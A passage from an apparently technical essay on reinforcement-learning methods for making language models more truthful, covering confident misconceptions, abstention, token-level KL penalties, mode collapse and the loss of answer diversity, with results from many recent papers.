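The difficulty may lie in starting the answer. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tests this by giving a model the first token of the correct answer and letting it complete the rest. For comparison, it also gives the model the first tokens of equally probable wrong answers of the same type. If the model can complete the correct answer from its first token, most of the missing probability was at that token. Training could use similar cues to put true answers into a group, but the policy would not have sampled those answers without the cues, so the algorithm would need to correct for that.

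These missing answers may matter for larger models too. *On the Tip of the Tongue* cites a 2026 study by Calderon and colleagues in which recalling facts limited frontier models more than storing them did.

### Why confidence is a poor guide to misconceptions

Common misconceptions are especially hard to correct. A model that learned one from its training text may repeat it almost every time, so fine-tuning has few other answers to select from. The classifier must also correctly classify the popular answer as false.

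A reward based on the model's own confidence fails to distinguish a misconception from the truth that contradicts it. The scorer Tian and colleagues built gives both about the same score because it ignores whether a claim agrees with the model's most common answer.

Rewarding a claim by the share of samples that agree with it would be worse. Suppose a model is asked how much of their brains humans use, and it answers "10%" in 98% of samples and the truth, "nearly all", in the other 2%. The reward would be 0.98 for the misconception and 0.02 for the truth. At β = 0.2, the target distribution would give the true answer only 0.02% of the time, down from 2%.

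Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how common such errors are in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer and 15 sampled answers were all wrong and meant the same thing. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

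The researchers then tested several ways of detecting errors. One was semantic entropy, which is calculated over claims instead of wordings and is zero if all the sampled answers mean the same thing. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on science questions. Each figure is the probability that the method gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

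| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same, combined with a probe on another model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

A second model helps because models often make different mistakes. Where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that misconceptions in the training data may cause self-consistent errors. The low overlap suggests that widely shared misconceptions explain only some of these errors, although the comparison was with a much larger model. For the errors that models share, a developer would need documents or human labels that contradict them.

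The study probably overstates how many of these errors GRPO could not correct. Tan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes likely answers even more likely. At a temperature of 1, which is common in GRPO, some of the answers would vary.

### Teaching a model to abstain first

When a model rarely gives the true answer, training can still replace a false answer with "I don't know", provided that the model sometimes says so already. For example, suppose the reference model answers a question correctly 0.1% of the time and abstains 5% of the time, and either response earns a reward of 1. A group of eight outputs then contains at least one rewarded output 34% of the time, compared with 0.8% when only the true answer earns a reward. At β = 0.2, the target gives a false answer 11% of the time instead of 87%, almost entirely because it abstains more often.

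This fits the results of Chen, Asai and colleagues, whose larger model abstained on about 9% of PopQA questions before training and 55.2% afterwards. But 9% is an average, and the chance of abstaining may differ between questions. A model that confidently repeats a misconception may hardly ever abstain on it, and GRPO would then have no abstention to reward either.

A developer could get the model to abstain sometimes before reinforcement learning begins, either by telling it in the prompt that it may abstain or through a stage of imitation training. Using the resulting model as the reference would also stop the drift penalty from discouraging abstention. The imitation stage should be short and include questions the model can answer. Otherwise the model may learn to abstain too often, as Wei and colleagues' imitation-trained model did on grade-school mathematics.

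### Different penalties for different tokens

Applying the same β to every token treats a confident name or date like an uncertain choice between two arguments. In *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced Archer, a method that treats the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each response as reasoning and the rest as knowledge. They based this split on their finding that the lowest-entropy tokens in mathematical answers were mostly factual terms or word endings, while high-entropy tokens often marked a step in the reasoning.

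Archer applies a drift penalty with β = 0.001 to low-entropy tokens and none to the others. It also lets the probabilities of high-entropy tokens change by up to 50% before clipping, compared with 20% for low-entropy ones. On six mathematics tests, Qwen3-8B averaged 49.7% before training, 63.3% after ordinary GRPO without a penalty and 67.9% with Archer.

A smaller model trained on code did best with a mild low-entropy penalty. It solved 26.6% of problems with no penalty, 29.4% at β = 0.001 and 26.2% at β = 0.005. Without the penalty, entropy fell quickly and the outputs became repetitive, while the strongest penalty slowed learning.

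Other methods also restrain confident tokens. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) drops the reward gradient for low-entropy tokens. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) instead adds KL constraints to these tokens and varies their strength according to how much each token contributes to the loss of entropy. Liu and colleagues compared Archer with a version that dropped low-entropy tokens, and Archer scored slightly higher, at 67.1% against 66.0%.

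All three methods have the same weakness for truth training. Low entropy shows that a model is confident, whether its answer is true or false. Archer would preserve a confident false date as well as a true one, and ignoring low-entropy tokens would prevent the truth reward from directly correcting the false one. The results also come from mathematics and code, where better reasoning can fix many wrong answers without changing any stored fact.

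A more suitable rule would also use the truth classifier. For example, it could weaken the penalty on confident tokens in claims the classifier rejects and leave it unchanged on the rest. The model could then move away from confident errors more easily, but false rejections would do more damage, because the penalty would protect true claims less when the classifier rejected them by mistake.

### Making wrong answers easier to detect

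Another approach is to make the errors that remain easier to notice. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, found that LLaMA3-8B gave ten identical responses for about 12% of its hallucinations on SQuAD, a set of questions based on Wikipedia. Semantic entropy cannot detect these errors, so the researchers trained models to vary their answers more.

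The models were trained on varied wordings of correct answers, not on varied wrong answers. For each question, another step of the procedure generated several wordings of the correct answer, and a language model checked that they all meant the same thing. In one version, the model being trained learned to imitate each wording. In the other, DPO trained it to prefer a list of different wordings to a list of near-repetitions.

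After imitation training, semantic entropy rose more for wrong answers than for right ones. One explanation is that a model that strongly favours one fact can change the wording without changing the claim, while a model with weaker evidence makes different claims. At a threshold that passed 80% of true answers, the share of hallucinations that also passed fell after training from 33.7% to 19.0% on NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, and from 30.3% to 22.4% on SQuAD.

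On NQ-Open, however, imitating single correct answers improved detection for LLaMA3-8B more than imitating varied answers did. Imitating varied answers also lowered the model's accuracy on TriviaQA from 69.3% to 60.8%, though imitating single answers lowered it further, to 55.5%. DPO left accuracy almost unchanged at 69.5% and generally improved detection. Semantic entropy can also flag a question as uncertain simply because it has several correct answers with different meanings.

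This training does not itself make answers more truthful, but might prepare a model for training that does. If a false answer becomes less dominant, a group is more likely to contain a response the classifier can reward, such as the true answer or an abstention. Li and colleagues did not test this combination. The combination would probably work best with the more varied model as the reference, because a penalty measured from the original would pull the policy back towards repeating the same answer.

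### Learning from other questions

Training can change the answer to a question even if it never gets a useful signal from that question, because the model uses the same weights for every prompt. A partial correction from training on other questions could be enough. If it raised the probability of the true answer from 0.1% to 5%, the share of mixed groups of eight would rise from 0.8% to 34%, and the truth reward could then reinforce the true answer directly.

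General habits seem to transfer, since the Llama-2 models that Tian and colleagues trained made fewer false claims about people and medical conditions that were not in the training data. Training on confidence scores reduced false claims without adding correct ones, which suggests that the model mainly learned to leave out claims it was unsure of. That habit would not remove confident errors. Training on document-based scores also added correct claims. The model may have become better at recalling facts, or it may have learned to choose facts it was more likely to get right.

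Two papers examine recall more directly. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), models answer simple factual questions without documents or written reasoning and receive a yes/no reward. This setup makes it easier to attribute any gain to recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train the reasoning a model writes before answering from memory. Such reasoning could help with the Volvo B58, for instance, if the model learned to check whether a name refers to a vehicle or an engine.

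Transfer is less likely for arbitrary facts. Correcting one person's birthday gives no information about another's, although it may encourage a model to abstain on both. Corrections to misconceptions might transfer better, since a model could learn to give less weight to popular claims that reliable sources reject. A developer could test this by grouping unseen questions by the reference model's probability of a true answer, then measuring the change in accuracy in each group. If accuracy improved only where that probability was already above about 10%, the confident errors would remain even if average accuracy had risen.

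## Varied outputs: diversity among true answers

Many prompts have more than one true answer. A request to name a cellist has hundreds, and a request for a biography has far more. Training for truth should remove the false answers and leave the model able to give the true ones. Researchers call it mode collapse when a trained model gives only one or a few of the true answers.

### Equal rewards keep the original proportions

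Suppose a reference model answers "Name a cellist" with "Yo-Yo Ma" 50% of the time, "Pablo Casals" 5% and "Jacqueline du Pré" 5%. It names each of four violinists 10% of the time. If naming a cellist gets a reward of 1 and naming a violinist gets 0, the ratio rule given earlier implies that the three cellists keep their original proportions in the target at every β. As β approaches zero, Ma's share rises to 83% and the other two cellists' shares rise to about 8% each.

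The target therefore keeps common true answers common and rare ones rare. If a lesser-known cellist appears in one in a million of the reference model's outputs, that cellist appears in fewer than two in a million of the target's.

The entropy over answers falls from 1.57 to 0.57 nats in this example. The whole fall comes from removing violinists, since the entropy among the cellists alone was already 0.57 nats. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) likewise distinguishes removing wrong answers from losing variety among correct ones, for reinforcement learning in general. It proposes penalising only changes in the mix of correct answers, as CoKL does, but with the direction of KL reversed. On mathematics problems, this worked better than an ordinary KL penalty of similar strength.

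### Small differences in score

True answers keep their original proportions only if they all receive the same reward. Suppose two true answers are equally likely under the reference model, and a graded classifier scores one 0.98 and the other 0.95. The target distribution multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by exp(0.03/β). At β = 0.01 this factor is e³, so the first answer becomes about 20 times as likely as the second.

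A gap of 0.03 could easily be noise, for example because one answer happens to share wording with a document the classifier used. Suppose a classifier scores 1,000 equally likely true answers, and the scores differ only by normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.02, fixed for each answer. At β = 0.01, the target has roughly as much entropy as a choice among 135 equally likely answers. At β = 0.001, one answer usually gets most of the probability.

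A yes/no verdict avoids this problem only if the classifier is consistent. If it accepts one true answer 98% of the time and another 95% of the time, their average rewards are 0.98 and 0.95, and the ratio at β = 0.01 is again 20 to 1. If it always gives the same answer the same verdict, the true answers it accepts keep their proportions relative to one another, while those it rejects nearly disappear at low β.

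### The argument that the objective itself is narrow

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that mode collapse is often the correct solution to the training objective. They count a target distribution as diverse only if every high-reward output has a high probability. In two common settings, the target is concentrated, so the model's outputs lack diversity even if training reaches it exactly. When rewards vary and β is low, the highest-scoring outputs get nearly all the probability. When rewards are equal but the reference model gives one good output a much higher probability than the others, that output still dominates, whatever the value of β.

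This challenges a popular explanation, that reverse KL is at fault because it is "mode seeking" and forward KL is better because it is "mass covering". Those labels come from fitting a simple distribution to a complicated one. For example, a single bell curve fitted to two separate peaks settles on one of them under reverse KL and spreads over both under forward KL. A flexible model can represent both peaks, so it can match them under either measure.

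With a forward KL penalty, the target is β·π_ref(y|x)/(Λ − r(x,y)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Outputs with equal rewards again keep their original ratio. The table applies both formulas to the two answers scored 0.98 and 0.95, assuming they are the only possible outputs.

| β | Ratio under reverse KL | Ratio under forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.35 to 1 | 1.34 to 1 |
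| 0.01 | 20 to 1 | 6 to 1 |
| 0.001 | about 10 trillion to 1 | 60 to 1 |

Both targets become concentrated as β falls, as GX-Chen and colleagues say, but the forward-KL target is much less sensitive to small differences in score. They write in the abstract of the ICLR 2026 version of their paper that both penalties "tend to" specify concentrated targets under common settings, which seems about right.

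When rewards and reference probabilities both differ, β determines which output is more likely under the target. In one of the paper's examples, a common output has a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, while a rarer one has a reward of 1 and a reference log-probability of −5.95. The two are equally likely when β equals the difference in reward divided by the difference in log-probability, which is 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. The common output is more likely when β is above that value, and the rarer one is more likely when β is below it.

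The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce a random integer, either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the correct format. They used several values of β and random seeds. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs ended up giving only one of the two numbers, usually 1, which the original model already favoured.

This result shows that diversity can collapse even with equal rewards, but the target distribution does not fully explain the collapse. By the ratio rule, 1 and 2 should have kept their original proportions. Any run that settled on 2 had moved away from its target, and a run that gave only 1 had probably overshot it. Training noise can easily outweigh the weak penalty at low β.

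### MARA: a higher reward for rarer answers

GX-Chen and colleagues propose to fix the target by changing the reward. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), works on each batch of sampled outputs:

1. Choose a threshold above which an output counts as good.
2. Among the good outputs, pick the one that the reference model finds most likely. This is the anchor, z.
3. Replace the reward of every good output y with r(z) + β·ln[π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)]. Leave the other rewards unchanged.

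The extra reward exactly cancels the reference model's preference, so all good outputs have the same probability in the target. In the cellist example, "Yo-Yo Ma" is the anchor. At β = 0.01, "Pablo Casals" gets a reward of 1 + 0.01·ln 10, or 1.023, which makes it as likely as "Yo-Yo Ma".

In the experiment with 1 and 2, the model learned in many MARA runs to give the two numbers about equally often while keeping the correct format. The researchers also trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chatbot prompts, using a reward model, and then tested novelty by drawing ten answers to each prompt. In the table, RLOO is another on-policy algorithm, to which they added MARA. The last column estimates how many of the ten answers were meaningfully different.

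| Training | Reward from a separate model | Semantic diversity | Distinct answers out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

The evidence here is weaker than in the test with two numbers. MARA with forward KL gave the most distinct answers, but each count has a standard error of about 0.25, and semantic diversity did not improve. Ordinary GRPO had hardly reduced the number of distinct answers. In a drug design test, MARA found slightly more high-scoring molecules than a standard method (6,834 against 6,569 on one task), with about the same variety of structures.

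MARA carries a particular risk in truth training because it also promotes rare falsehoods that the classifier accepts. Suppose the reference model names a certain violinist once in 10,000 answers, and the classifier wrongly accepts that name every time. Under the ordinary target at low β, this answer appears about once in 6,000 outputs. Under MARA's target, it appears a quarter of the time, as often as each of the three cellists. Training can reinforce the name only after sampling it, but the name's rarity in the reference model no longer keeps it rare in the target.

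A truth classifier may also accept clumsy or repetitive sentences as long as they are true, and MARA would make these as likely as natural ones. It would therefore be safer to count outputs as good only if they pass a quality check as well as a truth check, and to choose a classifier that rarely accepts falsehoods.

### Collapse on the way to the target

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, blame the practice of maximising average reward. The average weights each outcome's reward by its probability, so an outcome that is already common gets a larger update. If training follows the exact gradient and adjusts one number (a logit) for each outcome, the ratio between any two outcomes i and j changes as follows:

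d/dt ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

Here p is an outcome's current probability and a is its advantage, which is its reward minus the current average reward. Two true answers with the same reward have the same advantage, so the more common one's lead in probability grows.

In the Yo-Yo Ma example, "Paris" starts at 30%, "He was born in Paris" at 10% and "Lyon" at 60%. Solving the equation for these values shows that "Paris" is 3 times as likely as the longer true answer at the start, 24 times as likely when 99% of answers are true, and 74 times as likely when 99.9% are. The ratio grows even though both wordings always earn the same reward and the calculation has no sampling noise.

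Sinha and colleagues say that this happens regardless of KL regularisation, but their equation describes only the effect of the reward. A drift penalty in the objective pushes the ratio back towards the original 3 to 1, which is exactly the ratio at the optimum. At a very low β, though, this effect is weak, and training may stop long before it has reversed the concentration. The equation also simplifies real training, because a language model can't adjust the probability of each outcome separately.

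Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each output's reward by how often its outcome occurs in the group. Suppose a group of eight contains five answers of "Yo-Yo Ma", one of "Pablo Casals" and two incorrect answers naming violinists. Each "Ma" then gets a reward of 1 ÷ (5/8), or 1.6, "Casals" gets 8 and the violinists get 0. The average is 2, so GRPO makes "Casals" much more likely and "Ma" slightly less likely. In practice, the method sets a minimum for the estimated frequency so that rare outcomes don't get extreme rewards.

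Without a drift penalty, this training has a stable point at which each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. The two true answers scored 0.98 and 0.95 would then get 50.8% and 49.2% of the probability. With a drift penalty, the result lies between this distribution and the reference model's.

The researchers tested the method on HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles with many valid solutions. They kept a KL penalty towards the original model. The table shows the share of valid solutions that each trained model found, averaged over five runs.

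| Training | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Boolean programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| GRPO with inverse probability scaling | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

These gains are large, but they come from comparing trained models with each other, so they don't show how much variety GRPO had removed. The results on causal graphs also depended on group size. The floor that gave 43.9% with groups of 16 gave 25.6% with groups of 32.

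Short factual answers resemble these puzzles because a program can count how often each one occurs. Long answers in a group of eight are usually all different, so each has a frequency of 1/8 and its reward becomes eight times as large. GRPO's division by the standard deviation then cancels the change. A developer would have to group biographies or stories by meaning for the method to have any effect.

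Graded truth scores can also give false answers most of the probability. If a hundred false answers each score 0.05, together they would get 72% of the probability, leaving 28% for the two true answers scored 0.98 and 0.95. Inverse probability scaling therefore works better with a yes/no reward, but like MARA, it would still promote any falsehood that the classifier accepts.

### Why these claims are compatible

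In contrast with both papers, Juneja and colleagues prove that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. They show that if the reference model gives every output nonzero probability, the optimal policy does too, because its formula multiplies each reference probability by an exponential, which is never zero.

The disagreement is mostly about what counts as collapse. In the graded example at β = 0.001, the true answer scored 0.95 has a probability of about one in ten trillion. This is more than zero, so Juneja and colleagues' result holds, but GX-Chen and colleagues would still call the target collapsed because the answer would almost never appear. Sinha and colleagues' equation describes the path of training, so it contradicts neither statement about the optimum.

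Collapse can also occur when the model cannot represent the target. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a low β then pushes training towards a narrow policy, even with a yes/no reward. Suppose a model can keep both Paris wordings in their original ratio only if it also answers "Lyon" 1% of the time, but can avoid "Lyon" completely by always answering "Paris". The varied policy scores higher at β = 0.1 (0.904 against 0.880), but the narrow policy scores higher at β = 0.001 (0.999 against 0.989). The two scores are equal at a β of about 0.03.

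The older explanation is also partly true in this case. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) still attributes the problem to the reverse KL divergence between policy and target. The direction of the divergence can matter a great deal when the model cannot match the target, though it matters little otherwise.

### Variety lost before truth training begins

The target keeps the reference model's proportions, so any narrowness in the reference model carries over. Most reference models have already gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which they learn to imitate good responses to a collection of prompts.

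Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured how fine-tuning affects the variety of a model's responses. They fine-tuned six general models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on a public set of instructions, and compared repeated responses to the same prompts. Their overlap score, from 0 to 100, rises when responses share more words and phrases. Another language model rated the quality of the responses from 0 to 5. The table gives the results for OLMo-2-13B.

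| Training | Stories: overlap | Stories: quality | Short prompts: overlap | Short prompts: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.3 | 3.7 | 13.9 | 3.8 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 24.5 | 4.8 | 45.0 | 4.3 |
| λ-PR, a method that favours diversity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| TOFU, the paper's method | 11.9 | 4.6 | 21.3 | 4.1 |

Ordinary fine-tuning increased overlap in 11 of the 12 comparisons across models and tasks. The exception was Qwen-3-8B on stories, where earlier training seems to have affected the original model. The researchers suggest that overlap increases because the model neglects rare patterns in the fine-tuning data and forgets some of the variety it learned in pre-training.

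TOFU (tempered focal loss) addresses both. It gives more weight to tokens to which the model still assigns low probability, and it puts less pressure on the model to give the exact token in the training text a probability near 1. It recovered much of the lost variety and reduced quality only slightly. λ-PR's responses hardly overlapped but were much worse, which is a reason not to pursue variety by itself.

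TOFU scored about the same as ordinary fine-tuning on two multiple-choice tests of knowledge. This suggests the model kept what it had learned, but these tests don't measure whether its more varied free text is true. The overlap score measures wording rather than meaning, although TOFU also did best on a benchmark that counts meaningfully different responses.

A model's responses can become more varied in wording while becoming less varied in meaning. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models at each stage of training. Vocabulary often stayed as varied as before or became more varied, while semantic diversity fell sharply.

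| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Semantic diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7% | 93% |

Think, which lost the most diversity during supervised fine-tuning, had learned from the outputs of only two other models. Reinforcement learning changed the diversity of Think and Instruct relatively little on average, even though it had no KL penalty. This counts against the idea that reinforcement learning always causes a severe collapse in diversity. On one set of mathematics problems, however, it reduced Instruct's diversity by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's.

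Karouzos and colleagues also distinguished the diversity lost by removing errors from the diversity lost among correct outputs. On a test of following instructions, 83% of the fall in diversity remained when they counted only correct responses. On a set of programming problems, 38% remained, so most of the lost diversity was among wrong programs. A raw measure of diversity can therefore exaggerate the harm by very different amounts on different tasks.

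Given these results, the choice of reference model in truth training matters for variety as well as for honesty. If the reference model has already lost most of its variety, keeping the fine-tuned model close to it preserves very little variety.

### A biography, a list of ideas and a short story

The value of variety depends on the prompt. The table compares requests for a biography of Yo-Yo Ma, a list of ten ways to reuse glass jars, and a short story about a dragon.

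| Prompt | Error worth removing | Harmless variety | Variety a truth classifier may wrongly suppress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biography | Different birthplaces or dates | Wording and order | True but obscure facts |
| List of ideas | Ideas that rest on false claims, such as that any jar is safe in an oven | Wording and order | Unusual ideas that no document mentions |
| Short story | Usually none | Wording, which is also part of the story's value | Invented people, places and events |

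In the biography, truth training should reduce variety in any claim that has only one correct value. It should not reduce variety in which facts the model mentions, but some reduction is hard to avoid. Suppose half of a model's biographies mention a famous concert and the other half mention an obscure one. The model describes the famous concert correctly 98% of the time and the obscure one 60% of the time. If all the other claims are true, conditioning on truth lowers the share of biographies that mention the obscure concert from 50% to 38%. This is a reasonable result of removing errors, but a classifier that also treats undocumented facts as false would lower the share further for no good reason.

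Chen, Asai and colleagues found that their trained model made about as many correct claims per biography as before. Its outputs may still have become less varied, because the model could now be giving the same eight or nine facts every time.

Checking the whole list of ideas at once favours conventional suggestions. If a classifier wrongly rejects 5% of unusual ideas and 1% of familiar ones, a list of ten unusual ideas passes 60% of the time and a list of ten familiar ones passes 90% of the time. If the classifier always gives the same verdict on a given list, training raises the probability of familiar lists relative to unusual ones by a factor of about 1.5. If its verdict on the same list varies randomly, the average rewards differ by 0.31, and the factor is about 21 at β = 0.1.

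Originality and truth may also be in tension. *CREATE* (2026), a benchmark of creative association, scores models on chains of connected claims. Its measure of creative usefulness fell steadily as the researchers required a larger share of each chain to be factually correct. Part of that fall was inevitable, because a stricter filter can only remove chains, but the result shows that some of the variety in a creative list may come from errors.

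Training with a truth reward could harm the short story most and improve it least. A constant reward would leave the model's stories unchanged, but a classifier that sometimes misclassifies invention as error rewards some kinds of story more than others. If it randomly rejects 30% of fantasy stories and 5% of realistic ones, the ratio of realistic to fantasy stories rises by a factor of 12 at β = 0.1. The simplest protection is to leave fiction out of the truth reward and measure drift on a separate set of story prompts.

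Ordinary quality scores may not reveal a loss of variety. In Karouzos and colleagues' study, the final Think and Instruct models wrote better stories than the base model in more than 97% of comparisons, but the variety among 16 stories had fallen from the equivalent of 6.9 completely different ones to about 2.6. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) explains that this can happen because a metric that scores one output at a time doesn't measure how alike the outputs are.

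### What nobody seems to have measured

Researchers who train models with truth rewards usually report accuracy, abstention, length or general ability. No published study appears to have measured how many different true answers a model gives to the same prompt for a biography, list or story before and after such training. The studies of diversity described here used other rewards, supervised fine-tuning or puzzles with known sets of solutions.

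The closest evidence comes from methods that reduce false claims without training the model. *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (2025) tested three of them on models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Having a model verify its own draft usually increased divergent creativity, the ability to produce varied solutions. Comparing the predictions of early and late layers reduced it, and retrieving documents made little difference, possibly because the retrieval worked poorly. Greater accuracy does not seem to require less creativity, but these results don't show what happens when a truth reward changes a model's weights.

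To measure diversity among true answers directly, researchers could sample perhaps 50 outputs per prompt before and after training, discard the false ones and group the rest by meaning. They would need to compare equal numbers of true outputs, since a more accurate model would otherwise have more chances to show variety. For stories, they would keep every coherent output, because discarding those the classifier wrongly labels false would distort the measurement.
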